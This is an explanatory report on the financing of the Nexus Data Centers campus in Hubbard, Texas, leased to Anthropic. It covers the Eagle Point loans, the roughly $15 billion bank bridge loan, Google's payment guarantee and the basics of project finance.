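# How the Nexus Data Centers campus in Texas, leased to Anthropic, is financed

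## What is being built in Hubbard, Texas, and who is involved?

Nexus Data Centers, a developer in The Woodlands, Texas, is building a data center campus with its own gas-fired power plant outside Hubbard, a small city about 70 miles south of Dallas. The buildings will hold computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has leased the campus. A group of banks led by Morgan Stanley is lending about $15 billion, and the investment firm Eagle Point is the largest investor in a riskier loan of about $1.3 billion. Google has promised to cover certain payments if Anthropic fails to make them.

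Much of that outline comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Bloomberg's source for Anthropic's tenancy and the total of roughly $16 billion was a person familiar with the project, according to TNW's *A $1.3bn loan will help build a Texas data centre for Anthropic* (2026). Nexus declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic did not respond. The parties themselves have disclosed less. Nexus has registered two buildings with the state and announced an investor, and Eagle Point has announced its own loans.

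### The campus

Nexus's land lies in Hill County, between Highway 171 and County Road 3369. Reports differ on its size. The Lakelander, a local newspaper, put it at about 2,000 acres in *Commissioners approve Hubbard data center reinvestment zone* (2026). In March 2026, the Financial Times gave 2,800 acres, according to Coinlive's summary, and Eagle Point gave about 2,900, or roughly four and a half square miles. A neighbouring tract may account for some of the difference, since *Nexus*, Baxtel's industry directory entry, mentions land north of the campus that Nexus holds for a second campus.

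The plan in February was for four data center buildings of 400,000 square feet each, plus a power plant large enough to run them. The plant will burn natural gas and generate up to 1.6 gigawatts, according to Reuters figures that Tolomia relayed in *Google is backstopping a $15 billion loan* (2026). This is behind-the-meter power, meaning electricity generated on the customer's own site instead of drawn from the public grid. Developers choose it mainly for speed, because the queue for a large grid connection in Texas is long and getting longer, as w.media noted in *Eagle Point loan greenlights first phase of Nexus' hyperscale campus* (2026). Eagle Point said it made the loan partly because Nexus controls scarce gas engines. The drawback of on-site power is that a campus with no grid connection cannot run computers, and so cannot earn much, until its own plant works.

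It isn't clear whether Nexus has every permit it needs for that plant, which would matter to a lender. Its representatives told the county in February that the state's environmental regulator had issued permits, and in March the company described the campus as "fully permitted". Baxtel, however, lists the state air permit as pending. Both accounts could be true if the plant needs more than one permit, or if Nexus enlarged it after February.

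The industry sizes a campus by electrical power more than by floor area, and the published figures for this one are hard to reconcile. The Financial Times reported about 500 megawatts by the end of 2026 and as much as 7.7 gigawatts eventually, with a first phase costing more than $5 billion. *Google backs $5B Texas AI data center for Anthropic* gave the same figures. Five hundred megawatts is about the output of one mid-sized gas-fired power station. The larger figure is about fifteen times that and nearly five times what the planned power plant could generate, so it is probably what Nexus hopes the site might eventually hold. Eagle Point tied the $16 billion August financing to the first phase, so that money does not pay for 7.7 gigawatts.

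By August, w.media put the capacity at up to 600 megawatts, still well under half of the plant's 1.6 gigawatts. An off-grid plant needs spare engines for breakdowns and maintenance, and cooling takes power too, but these probably explain only part of the difference. More likely, the plant is big enough for all four buildings, while the 500 and 600 megawatt figures cover only some of them.

The dates don't match well either. Texas requires developers to register large construction projects so the state can check them for disabled access, and these registrations are the best public evidence of the building schedule. In the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) for the first building, HB1, Nexus gave a size of 491,378 square feet, an estimated cost of $400 million, a start date of January 6, 2026 and a completion date of October 29,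 2027. The department's second *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026), for HB2, lists the same size and cost, a start date of June 30, 2026 and a completion date of January 5, 2028.

So Nexus expects to finish its first building ten months, and its second a year, after the date by which the March report said 500 megawatts would be available. The March date may have referred to electricity rather than working computers. Eagle Point wrote that month of a "path to power within the next 12 months", which points to early 2027. Nexus could also hand over part of a building before finishing the rest. But the registrations date from June and carry the developer's own estimates, so late 2027 looks like the safer date for a finished building. The difference matters to the lenders because interest on a construction loan starts when the borrower draws the money, while rent normally starts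 only when the tenant can use the space.

At the $400 million per building given in the registrations, four buildings would cost $1.6 billion, a tenth of the financing. Most of the rest presumably pays for the power plant, electrical and cooling equipment, and interest during construction. The financing does not cover the AI chips Anthropic intends to install, which are tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs with Broadcom. Tolomia reported that a separate financing arrangement with Broadcom pays for them.

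Nexus will probably pay ordinary county taxes on all this. It had asked Hill County for a ten-year agreement fixing its payments in advance, and residents objected. In April the county's top official announced that the company had withdrawn from the talks, as The Lakelander reported in *Nexus pulls out of county tax abatement negotiations* (2026); the official did not know why. The county then passed a moratorium on data centers, apparently the first by any Texas county. After a lawsuit, it replaced the moratorium in early June with a checklist of requirements for developers, as Goldenstein reported in *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* (2026). Nexus registered HB2 three weeks later.

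### The companies

Hubbard is Nexus's first campus. *Nexus Partners With Transition Equity Partners*, the company's December 2025 announcement, describes its founders as infrastructure veterans with a combined record of more than $155 billion in projects. By March 2026 the figure had risen to $180 billion. Both figures refer to projects the founders built elsewhere, as Nexus itself has yet to complete anything.

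Transition Equity Partners is a private equity firm founded in 2020 that specialises in energy infrastructure. It became an owner of Nexus in December 2025 through what Nexus called a "large strategic equity investment". Nexus did not give the amount.

Anthropic won a competitive process to become the main tenant, according to Bloomberg. The lease gives it a large new site that it does not have to build or own.

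Google, part of Alphabet, is the guarantor. It also held earlier stakes in the tenant, Anthropic, and agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $40 billion more. Anthropic's computers in Hubbard will run on chips that Google helped to design.

Morgan Stanley, the Wall Street investment bank, leads the group of banks that is making the largest loan.

Eagle Point Credit Management, of Greenwich, Connecticut, lends money on behalf of institutions and individual investors. It manages about $14 billion, less than the banks are lending to this project, and had lent to Nexus before the banks became involved.

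### How project finance works

In project finance, lenders make a loan to a company that owns a single project, and they expect repayment from that project's income, not from its parent's other business. Lenders to an established company can usually rely on income from its whole business, so if one factory does badly, income from the others can still cover the loan.

The developer begins by setting up a new company to own the project and nothing else. In Hubbard, the registered owner of both buildings is Nexus Data Centers Hubbard LLC. The developer then finds a tenant who will sign a lease, usually before much has been built. The lease lets the project company borrow against future rent to pay for construction. Once the building is ready, the tenant pays rent, which the company uses to cover running costs and then to repay its lenders. The owners keep whatever remains. If the project fails,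 the lenders can normally seize it, but they have little or no claim on the developer's other assets.

Senior debt is repaid first, so it is the safest. A HoldCo loan, a kind of mezzanine debt, goes to the holding company that owns the project company. The holding company has no rent of its own, so it can repay its lender only from what is left after the project company has paid the senior lenders.

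Suppose a project collects $100 million a year in rent and spends $10 million on running costs. It owes its senior lenders $70 million a year, and the holding company that owns it owes the HoldCo lender $12 million a year. These figures are invented, but the order of payment is typical. The table shows how the money is distributed in one good year and two bad ones, in millions of dollars.

| Rent collected | Running costs | Senior lenders receive (owed 70) | HoldCo lender receives (owed 12) | Left for the owners |
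|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 70 | 12 | 8 |
| 85 | 10 | 70 | 5 | 0 |
| 60 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

When rent falls by 15%, the senior lenders lose nothing, while the HoldCo lender loses more than half of what it is due, so HoldCo lenders ask for a higher interest rate. In Hubbard, the banks hold the senior debt of about $15 billion, and Eagle Point and its co-investors hold the HoldCo loan of about $1.3 billion.

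Most of the banks' money is a bridge loan, which Reuters put at $14 billion. A bridge loan is a short-term loan meant to be replaced by longer-term debt. The rest of the money is a revolving credit facility, a credit line that the borrower can draw, repay and draw again up to a limit. Banks will often carry the risk of a building site for a year or two but prefer not to hold the debt for decades, so they plan from the start for someone else to take it over. Octus' *Anthropic-Linked Nexus Data Centers Lining Up Roughly $15B in Bridge Financing* cites a source who expected bonds or new loans to replace the bridge loan in the fall of 2026. Repaying one debt with the proceeds of another is called refinancing, and it depends on finding new lenders.

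To sell bonds, Nexus would need a credit rating, a specialist agency's grade of how likely a borrower is to repay. Ratings fall into two categories: investment grade, which is safer, and high-yield, also known as junk. High-yield debt is more likely to default, so it pays more interest. Bloomberg reported that Nexus might sell high-yield bonds. Google's rating is investment grade.

A guarantee, or backstop, is a promise by one company to pay if another fails to. In the last row of the table, a guarantor that had promised to cover the rent would pay the missing $40 million, and everyone would be paid in full. The lenders would then care less about the tenant's finances and more about the guarantor's. How well a guarantee protects them depends on its exact terms. Google's reportedly covers four Anthropic leases and the related power-purchase agreements (long-term contracts to buy electricity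 from a particular plant), and only to the minimum extent the lenders required.

### Why a project like this struggles to borrow

When Nexus approached the banks, it had no finished campus and no rent from other properties. The banks couldn't check whether its earlier projects had opened on time and within budget, so they had to rely on the careers of the people in charge. They also had to trust those people to build a large power plant and the data centers at the same time. Both are difficult projects, and a long delay to either would delay the rent.

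The tenant's age is also a concern for lenders, because repaying $15 billion will take many years of rent and Anthropic has existed for about five. A senior lender earns only the agreed interest however well Anthropic does, and could lose a great deal if the company runs short of money. Lenders therefore give more weight to a long record of steady profit, which a company this young can't have, than to fast growth.

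Nexus is relying almost entirely on Anthropic, whereas a landlord with several tenants can lose one and still make most of its payments. If Anthropic left, Nexus would have to find another company that wanted an enormous AI data center in rural Hill County. The whole industry could well be cutting back at the time, because the conditions that hurt one AI company would probably hurt its rivals too. The land would be worth far less than the debt.

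Other developers have run into the same problem. Nscale, a young company that rents out AI computing power, wants to develop a 460-megawatt data center that Anthropic plans to use. The chipmaker Nvidia has been in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of the project's debt, according to The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider's $45 Billion Anthropic Project*, though the two companies had not signed a deal when the article was published.

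## Who paid for the project before the banks arrived?

Nexus had two outside backers before the banks. Eagle Point lent it money in late 2025 and again in March 2026, and Transition Equity Partners bought part of the company in December 2025. Eagle Point's two loans nominally totaled at least $200 million, little more than 1% of the roughly $16 billion that followed. But Nexus began raising that money before anyone had publicly named a tenant or a guarantor, and it paid close to 15% a year on some of it.

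### The land and the first loan

Eagle Point started work on a loan for Nexus around September 2025, according to Bloomberg's source, as relayed by TNW. At that stage, it planned to lend about $150 million as senior debt, secured by the Hubbard land, which it could seize and sell if Nexus failed to pay.

Nexus seems to have already owned the land, according to 金融界's *Anthropic关联数据中心获13亿美元私募信贷贷款，AI基建融资再添巨型交易* (2026), a Chinese account of the same Bloomberg report. It isn't clear whose money bought it, but the founders' own money seems the most likely source, since Transition Equity Partners' investment closed only in December.

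Spread over 2,900 acres, $150 million is about $52,000 an acre, several times what farmland in that part of Texas usually costs. Eagle Point can't have expected to get its money back by selling the site as farmland. The site was worth more because somebody could build a data center campus there, which needs a lot of power, and Eagle Point later praised its "direct access to natural gas". That extra value depends on demand for data centers. If demand collapsed, Nexus would be more likely to default, and the land would fetch less at the same time.

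Eagle Point may have ended up lending more. Bloomberg's source said the two companies raised the amount and reworked the structure several times before reaching the August deal. Eagle Point has described the first loan only as "nine-figure", meaning at least $100 million but less than $1 billion. That loan had evidently closed by December 31, because a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filing for that date lists a loan to the same borrower.

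The borrower was Nexus Apex Holdings, a subsidiary of Nexus Data Centers. "Apex" is also w.media's name for the Hubbard campus. Lending to the subsidiary probably gave Eagle Point a more direct claim on the Hubbard assets than lending to the parent would have.

### Transition Equity Partners' investment

Transition Equity Partners supplied equity, meaning it received a share of the company instead of a promise of repayment. Like any owner, it is paid only after all the lenders.

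Lenders want a project to have equity, the owners' money, because it takes the first losses. If a site costs $250 million, and the owners put in $100 million and a lender $150 million, the site can lose 40% of its value before the lender loses anything. Eagle Point said in March that it was committed to a "conservative capital structure", which normally means a substantial share of equity, but it didn't give a ratio.

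Nexus called the investment "large" but gave no figure, so the size of that layer is unknown. Transition Equity Partners describes itself as a mid-market firm, which backs medium-sized companies, so the investment may have been large by that standard but tiny compared with the cost of the campus. The money also went to the parent company, which planned campuses "across the United States", so some of it may have been spent on other sites.

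The money was clearly meant for Hubbard first, though. Ivan Van der Walt, Nexus's chief executive, said it would let the company "lock in critical equipment" for its first campus and speed up work there. In the same December announcement, Nexus introduced a new chief financial officer, Brent Wahl, whose job was partly to strengthen the company's finances.

Nexus also said that construction in Hubbard had begun earlier in 2025. The state registration for the first building lists a start date of January 6, 2026, so the earlier work was probably site preparation, such as clearing and grading. Some of this work must have been done before Transition Equity Partners' investment closed, and perhaps before Eagle Point's first loan.

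### The March loan and the gas engines

Eagle Point announced its second loan to Nexus Apex Holdings on March 12, 2026. Like the first, it was senior, secured and "nine-figure". Eagle Point said the two loans would support further development of the campus but did not break down the spending. Its reasons for lending, which are the best clue to how the money would be spent, were mostly about power: the gas engines, the nearby gas supply and the prospect of electricity within a year.

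In project finance, a developer usually signs a tenant and then borrows against the lease. From what was public, Nexus appears to have committed to a design and equipment before it had a tenant. w.media's *Nexus Data Centers to develop a new sustainable AI data center* (2025) reported that by early December 2025 Nexus was developing a 600-megawatt, gas-powered campus in Hubbard. Nexus had also signed a preliminary agreement in June 2025 with AirJoule Technologies, which was to supply some of the cooling water by using waste heat from the campus and its power plant to extract water from the air. Anthropic's involvement became public only in March 2026, though the two companies may well have been talking privately before then. It isn't clear when Anthropic won the competition for the lease.

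Nexus ordered its engines before it had a signed lease because manufacturers can build only a limited number of large gas engines a year, and many data center developers now want them. A buyer generally has to pay a deposit to hold a place in the production schedule. Waiting for the lease would have delayed the engines, and therefore the first rent.

The engines probably also helped Nexus find its tenant. An AI company choosing between sites wants to know which will have electricity soonest, and a developer that has already ordered engines can give a much better answer than one that only plans to. Jennifer Powers, who runs infrastructure lending at Eagle Point, said that few other American campuses could offer so much power so soon, though Eagle Point has every reason to praise its own borrower. Still, Anthropic chose a developer that had never finished a campus, and it's hard to see what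 besides the prospect of early power would have outweighed that.

Buying the engines first was a gamble, because Nexus could have ended up with debts and no tenant. The engines reduce that risk for a lender because, unlike land in Hubbard, they can be trucked to a different site, and another developer might pay well for them while they are scarce. Eagle Point called its loans "asset-backed" and credited a team that specialises in equipment finance. According to Blue Vault (2026), that team had invested heavily in equipment leasing during 2025. It presumably had a good idea of what used machinery sells for.

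This protection has limits. Eagle Point did not list the assets that secured its loans. If Nexus had paid only deposits by March, the lender's collateral was a place in the manufacturer's queue rather than an engine, and the manufacturer might have had to approve any transfer. The engines are also scarce largely because of AI, so an AI slump that made the land hard to sell would probably lower their resale price too.

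### What the money cost

Octus reported the price of the loan on Eagle Point's books at December 31, 2025. It was three-month SOFR plus 11 percentage points.

SOFR reflects what financial firms pay to borrow dollars overnight against US government bonds, so it is close to a risk-free rate. The three-month version sets the rate for a quarter at a time. It was about 3.7% at the end of 2025, and the 11-point spread brought Nexus's total rate to about 14.7%. On an illustrative loan of $150 million, a year's interest would be about $22 million, including $16.5 million from the spread.

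Nexus had no rental income to pay this interest. A developer without rent can hold back part of the loan to cover the interest, ask its owners for more money, or agree with the lender to add unpaid interest to the debt. It isn't clear which of these Nexus did. At the end of 2025, its first building was still about two years from completion. If unpaid interest were added to the debt, $150 million at 14.7% would grow to about $200 million in that time, so borrowing at this rate makes sense only if cheaper financing soon replaces it.

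A lender would charge so much mainly because the loan could easily go wrong. The project had no income yet, and repayment depended on a later lender agreeing to put up far more money. That would happen only if Nexus found a good tenant and kept the power plant on schedule.

A rough calculation shows how much risk an 11-point spread can cover. If a lender made many one-year loans at 14.7%, and got back half of its principal and no interest whenever one failed, about one loan in six could fail before it earned less than the 3.7% available without risk. Eagle Point surely expected fewer failures, and the difference is its profit. It could probably ask for a good profit because few lenders will finance an unfinished site owned by a new developer, and even fewer will do so within months.

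The rate was not extreme by Eagle Point's standards. Eagle Point Credit Company, a fund it manages that is listed on the New York Stock Exchange, put $100 million into new investments in the first quarter of 2026 at an average expected yield of 18.9%, according to Benzinga's *Full Transcript* (2026) of the fund's results call. Most of the fund's portfolio is in the riskiest slices of pooled corporate loans, which receive only what is left after the pool's other investors are paid. A senior loan secured by land and perhaps engines should yield less.

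Nexus could instead have sold more shares. Raising $150 million that way would have saved the $22 million a year in interest, but it would have permanently given away a larger share of any profit from the campus. Waiting for a cheaper loan would have taken time, and Van der Walt said in March that in the AI race "speed is paramount". The interest was worth paying if the loan brought the engines months earlier and the engines brought Anthropic, but it would have made a bad position worse if no tenant had come.

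### Whose money it was, and whether Nexus repaid it

Eagle Point manages other people's money, so the investors in its funds bore the risk of these loans. Octus identified the holder in the December filing as "Eagle Point Credit", apparently the listed fund. That fund could have supplied only part of the money. The March loan alone was for at least $100 million, while the fund's new investments in the whole first quarter totaled $100 million, and at least some of those were unrelated to Nexus.

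Other Eagle Point funds probably held the rest. Several had asked the SEC for permission to invest together in the same companies, including Eagle Point Income Company, a smaller listed fund. Its portfolio manager, Dan Ko, told shareholders in August that its holdings outside pooled loans overlap a good deal with the larger fund's, though in smaller amounts (Eagle Point Income Company, *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Ko did not mention Nexus, but it is quite possible that ordinary shareholders in both funds were helping to pay for the Hill County site.

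Some evidence suggests that Nexus repaid the first loan quickly. On the larger fund's first-quarter call, its chief executive, Thomas Majewski, described an infrastructure investment that Eagle Point had arranged itself. He said the fund made the investment in the fourth quarter and "realized" it, or turned it back into cash, four months later at an attractive return. Benzinga's transcript gives the year as 2020, but that must be an error for 2025, because Majewski offered the investment as a recent example and Eagle Point launched its infrastructure lending strategy only in 2025, according to Blue Vault.

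Majewski did not name the borrower, but the description fits the first Nexus loan well. Eagle Point arranged that loan itself, it was in place by the end of December, and a new lending strategy can't have produced many other candidates. Four months from the fourth quarter of 2025 falls between February and April 2026, and Eagle Point announced its second Nexus loan in the middle of that period.

If this was the Nexus loan, the obvious explanation is that the second loan repaid the first. Nexus would then have received less new money than the two headline amounts suggest. For example, if the first loan was $150 million and the second $300 million, Nexus would have had a total of $300 million to spend before interest and fees, not $450 million. However, Eagle Point wrote in March that "these financings" would support further development, and the plural suggests that both loans were still outstanding.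 The fund might also have sold its share of the loan to another investor, in which case Nexus would still have owed the money.

### The fourth financing

In August, Van der Walt thanked Eagle Point for its support "across four financings", w.media reported. Three are easy to identify: the loan in place by December 2025, the loan announced in March 2026, and the HoldCo loan of about $1.3 billion that closed in August.

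The remaining financing was probably another loan made between March and August, since Eagle Point described the first two in March as a series of two. Nexus planned to start its second building at the end of June, while the banks were still putting their loan together, and would have needed to pay contractors and engine makers in the meantime. Van der Walt may instead have been counting an increase in one of the earlier loans as a separate financing. Either way, Nexus probably owed Eagle Point more by the summer than the March announcement suggests, unless it had already repaid some of the money.

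## How did Google's reported role change between March and July 2026?

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Google might lend Nexus money for construction. By the end of July, banks were preparing to lend about $15 billion, and Google was to guarantee certain payments that Anthropic would owe. No public source shows that Google made a construction loan. The project's price seemed to triple in that time, from $5 billion to $15 billion, and neither Nexus nor the banks have publicly explained why.

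### The March report

The Financial Times published its story on March 27, two weeks after Eagle Point announced its second loan. The headline, as carried in Newsquawk's *Google (GOOGL) nears deal to help finance multibillion-dollar data centre*, did not specify what kind of help Google would give. Telecom Live's *Google nears massive financing agreement for Anthropic's 500-megawatt data center project* reported that the newspaper's sources expected Google to finalize its support within weeks and thought it "could include" construction loans to Nexus.

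Banks were part of the plan from the beginning. Several were competing to finance the first phase by the middle of the year, and that phase could cost more than $5 billion. According to CoinGeek, the sources also said Google's strong credit rating should help the project borrow more cheaply.

That last detail suggests that Google was already considering a guarantee. If Google lends $2 billion to a project and a bank lends $3 billion, the bank still depends on the project's rent for repayment, and Google's credit rating doesn't make that rent safer. A Google loan could help the bank by taking the first losses, but that protection would depend on the size of the loan, not on Google's rating. The rating matters when Google promises to pay if somebody else doesn't. So the people who spoke to the Financial Times probably had some form of guarantee in mind, either alongside a loan or instead of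 one.

Later accounts made the loan sound more certain than it was. CoinGeek referred simply to Google's loan for the construction phase. The Energy Mag's *Google Backs $5B Texas Data Center for Anthropic, Deepening AI Infrastructure Push* said Google was "expected to offer construction financing". In July, Octus still described Google as "reportedly providing" it.

Google's support may have taken longer to settle than the sources expected, since four months passed before anyone reported an agreement. A dispute between Anthropic and the US government would have given both Google and the banks a reason to wait, though no report links it to the financing. In late February, the US Department of War labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered military contractors, including Google, to stop doing business with it. A federal judge temporarily blocked the label on the day the Financial Times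 story appeared, according to CoinGeek.

### The June talks about Anthropic's rent

On June 11, The Information reported that Anthropic planned to lease data centers and manage them itself, and that it had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements for American sites with a combined capacity of more than 1 gigawatt. Anthropic executives had also discussed having Google guarantee the rent, according to *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (Babu, 2026). Google told Reuters that it does not comment on rumors or speculation.

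Babu did not mention Nexus, and these agreements may mostly have been for other sites. In March, the Financial Times had already described the Hubbard campus as leased, whereas the June agreements were preliminary. A gigawatt split among 13 agreements averages about 77 megawatts each, while Nexus expected several hundred in Hubbard. Still, the talks show that Google and Anthropic were discussing rent guarantees as a general arrangement before anyone reported one for Hubbard.

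Anthropic's plan to hold leases itself helps explain why it wanted a guarantee. When an AI company rents computing power from a cloud provider, the provider usually deals with the landlord. If the AI company signs the lease, the landlord's lenders have to judge whether the company can keep paying rent for many years.

Google had already guaranteed billions of dollars in leases and debt for sites where it worked with Fluidstack, a data center startup, to supply Anthropic with TPUs, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. TNW noted a Bloomberg report that Google had backed debt payments at a number of American data centers. A guarantee in Hubbard would therefore have been familiar to Google and many lenders, and probably less unusual than a direct construction loan to a new developer.

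### The banks take over the lending

Octus's July report of a roughly $15 billion bridge loan contained nothing new about Google, but it made a large loan from Google look much less likely. The banks were now arranging to lend three times the cost reported in March. If they were willing to lend that much, Nexus had little need for Google's money.

The Wall Street Journal reported Google's new role on July 30. According to Newsquawk's *Banks in talks to lend USD 15bln for Anthropic data centre*, the Journal said Google "has provided guarantees" for billions of dollars of Anthropic's lease and power payments in case Anthropic defaults. Quartz (2026) combined similar accounts from CNBC and Reuters.

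The closest thing to a published reason for the change comes from Yicai's *谷歌担保背书 Anthropic得州数据中心正洽谈融资150 亿美元* (2026), which cites one source as saying that Google limited its guarantee to the minimum the banks required. This suggests that Google wanted to get the campus built while committing as little as possible. If so, a construction loan from Google would have made sense only if the banks had refused to lend enough.

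Anthropic's finances had also improved since March. In late May it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and in early June it said it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The banks may therefore have needed less from Google, though they clearly still wanted a guarantee.

It's uncertain how firm the guarantee was by July 30. Proximo's *Nexus plans $15bn US data centre financing* (2026) says Google "has agreed to backstop", which is weaker than the Journal's wording. The bank loan was still under negotiation and could change, according to The Energy Mag's *Nexus Seeks $15B for Anthropic Texas AI Data Center With Google Backstop*, and BTW Media noted that nobody had disclosed a signed agreement. Google may have signed a guarantee that would take effect only when the banks lent the money. Nexus and Anthropic declined to comment, and Google and Morgan Stanley did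 not respond, according to Quartz.

The financing completed in August does not appear to include a separate Google loan, because the banks' $15 billion and the $1.3 billion HoldCo loan already add up to slightly more than the reported total of roughly $16 billion. Google could have made a short-term loan in the spring that Nexus later repaid, or it could be one of the unnamed investors in the HoldCo loan, but there is no evidence for either.

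### How a guarantee differs from a loan for Google

By guaranteeing payments in Hubbard, Google could help Anthropic get a campus without providing cash at the start, as a lender does. It would have to pay only if the party responsible for the payments failed to make them. This left Google's cash available for other uses in 2026, including its own data centers and the up to $40 billion it had agreed to invest in Anthropic.

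Guaranteeing rent isn't necessarily safer than lending, though. Suppose Google could either lend $5 billion for two years of construction or guarantee rent of $700 million a year for 15 years. These figures are invented, and the table is based on the assumption that another lender repays Google's loan when the campus opens.

| What happens | Google as lender | Google as guarantor of the rent |
|---|---|---|
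| The project goes to plan | Pays out $5 billion and gets it back with interest | Pays nothing |
| Nexus runs out of money and never finishes | Loses whatever it can't recover by selling the unfinished site | Probably pays nothing, because no rent is due |
| Anthropic stops paying after five years of rent | Loses nothing, because it has already been repaid | Owes up to $7 billion over ten years, less any rent from a new tenant |

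A construction lender mainly risks that Nexus fails to build the campus, while a guarantor of the rent mainly risks that Anthropic fails to pay, and carries that risk for much longer. BTW Media similarly wrote that the reported structure at Hubbard could move part of Anthropic's credit risk to Google but leave the construction and power risks with other parties. Google's exposure depends on the terms of the guarantee, including whether Anthropic owes anything before the buildings are ready.

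Google also gives up some control by not lending. A construction lender usually pays out the loan in stages as it checks the work, and it can limit the developer's other borrowing and seize the project after a default. A guarantor has only the rights it negotiates. In Hubbard the banks have the lenders' powers, but Google was also expected to receive about 20% of the project, which may give it some say in how the project is run.

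### Why $5 billion became $15 billion

The two figures measure different things. The March figure was the cost of a first phase, which the Financial Times reported could exceed $5 billion. The July figure was the most that Nexus could borrow from the banks. About $1 billion of it was apparently the revolving credit facility, which Nexus might never fully use. The loan probably also has to cover fees and interest during construction, and perhaps the repayment of Eagle Point's earlier loans. The increase in building costs could therefore be well below $10 billion. None of the loan is for AI chips, which Anthropic is financing separately.

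The best-supported explanation is that the July loan covered more of the campus. The late-July reports describe four leases and a 1.6-gigawatt power plant. Nexus had planned four buildings since February, so there is probably one lease for each. But by March, construction was due to have started on only the first building, and Nexus did not register the second until June. The $5 billion may have been for one or two buildings and the $15 billion for all four.

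Eagle Point's August announcement complicates this, because the company still called the financed work the "first phase", w.media reported. Either Nexus had enlarged that phase since March, or its cost had about tripled. The first seems much more likely, since construction costs rarely triple in a few months.

The first two buildings are 23% larger in Nexus's filings with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation than in its February plan, but all four would still account for only about $1.6 billion.

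The power plant could account for much more. The March plan already included on-site gas power, but the $5 billion may not have covered the whole plant. At a rough guess of around $2 million per megawatt, 1.6 gigawatts would cost $3.2 billion, about a third of the difference between the two headline figures.

It is tempting to explain the increase with the published power figures. The March report gave 500 megawatts and $5 billion, or $10 million per megawatt. Dividing $15 billion by 1.6 gigawatts gives about $9.4 million. The match is so close that the project seems simply to have tripled in size. Park (2026), in *Anthropic Can’t Self-Fund Infrastructure Despite a $965 Billion Valuation*, made this kind of comparison, describing growth from 612 megawatts to 1.6 gigawatts. (Other accounts of the Financial Times story give 500 megawatts, not 612.)

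But the 1.6 gigawatts is how much electricity the plant could generate, while the 500 megawatts was probably how much the data centers could use, so the two figures don't show that the amount of computing has tripled.

In August, w.media gave the campus's capacity as up to 600 megawatts, but that figure may be out of date, since it was already the reported plan in December 2025. Using it would lead to the opposite conclusion, that costs had soared, because $15 billion divided by 600 megawatts is $25 million per megawatt, two and a half times the March figure.

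Nobody has published how much computing load the $15 billion pays for, so the cost per megawatt can't be calculated reliably. If the four buildings could eventually use 1.2 of the plant's 1.6 gigawatts, for example, the cost would be $12.5 million per megawatt. That would be only moderately above the March figure, and a larger first phase would explain most of the increase.

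## What does Google guarantee, and what does it get in return?

Google's guarantee in Hubbard has a limit, but nobody has published it. In return, Google was to receive about a fifth of the project. Nearly everything known about the deal comes from unnamed sources who spoke to reporters in July and August 2026. Google's parent, Alphabet, has disclosed much more about its combined data center guarantees, and those figures allow some guesses about the missing terms.

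### The reported terms

Google's guarantee covers Anthropic's rent under four data center leases and its payments for electricity from the on-site plant, according to Dunya News' *Google backs $15bn Texas AI data centre project for Anthropic* (2026), which carried Reuters' summary of a Wall Street Journal story.

The lenders had good reason to want the electricity payments guaranteed too. The plant will probably have no other large customer, so if Anthropic paid its rent but not its power bill, Nexus would struggle to repay its loans for the engines. Contracts like this usually combine a fixed charge, which the customer owes even if it uses no electricity, with a charge for fuel. A minimal guarantee would probably cover only the fixed charge, because an idle plant burns very little gas.

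Google reportedly guaranteed only the minimum the lenders required. In the invented project from the first section, running costs and senior debt took $80 million of the $100 million annual rent. A guarantee of $80 million a year would therefore protect the senior lenders but leave nothing for the HoldCo lender or the owners. The guarantee could also have a total limit. If that limit were $400 million, payments of $80 million a year would exhaust it after five years without rent.

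Google's 20% stake covers both the data centers and the power plant, Techstrong.it reported. It isn't clear whether Google has received the stake yet, or whether it will be in shares or in warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. Google took warrants from at least two other developers whose sites it supported.

### What happens if Anthropic misses a payment

The steps below show what could happen if Anthropic didn't pay the rent on one building, assumed here to be $20 million a month. Some of the steps come from reports about Hubbard, and the others are based on how such guarantees usually work.

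1. Anthropic defaults on the rent. Reported: a default by Anthropic triggers Google's obligation, and rent is one of the payments covered.
2. The landlord, a Nexus company, sends Anthropic a notice and waits. Usual practice: a tenant gets a short period to pay late.
3. The landlord claims the $20 million from Google. Usual practice: the lenders also take the right to make this claim themselves, so that the landlord can't give it up or bargain it away.
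4. Google pays, unless it has reached its limit. Reported: Google pays, and there is a limit. Nobody has reported how quickly it must pay.
5. The landlord pays its running costs and then the senior lenders, who receive what they would have received from Anthropic's rent. Usual practice.
6. Google tries to recover the $20 million from Anthropic. Usual practice, though a company that has just missed its rent may have little to recover.

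If Anthropic stopped paying altogether, Google wouldn't want to keep paying for empty buildings. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its SEC report for the quarter ending in June, describes two options the company has under its data center guarantees. It can take over the leases, to use the buildings itself or sublet them. It can also end a guarantee by making a termination payment, under certain conditions or after a set period.

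Google could lose much less if it took over a lease. It would still pay $20 million a month, but it would have a working data center designed for its own chips. If computing power were still scarce, Google might lose almost nothing. But if Anthropic had failed because demand for AI had collapsed, Google could be paying for a building it didn't need.

### Is it the rent or the debt that Google guarantees?

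The July accounts describe a guarantee of rent and electricity payments. According to 金融界, Bloomberg's source said in August that Google had agreed to guarantee the senior debt. The same description appears in Dina (2026), in *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center*, and in 凤凰网's *Anthropic德州数据中心获13亿私募贷，规模一年翻近9倍* (2026). But all three accounts seem to rely on the same Bloomberg report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

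The difference matters most if the buildings are late. If Nexus had drawn the whole $14 billion bridge loan at 7%, a rate invented for this example, it would owe about $980 million a year in interest. If the buildings opened a year late, the part of the loan set aside for interest could run out before Nexus received any rent.

If Google had guaranteed the debt, it would have to pay the lenders if Nexus couldn't. If it had guaranteed only the rent, it would normally owe nothing while the campus was unfinished, because a guarantor usually owes no more than the tenant does. The banks would then have to lend more, persuade the owners to put in more money or seize the unfinished campus.

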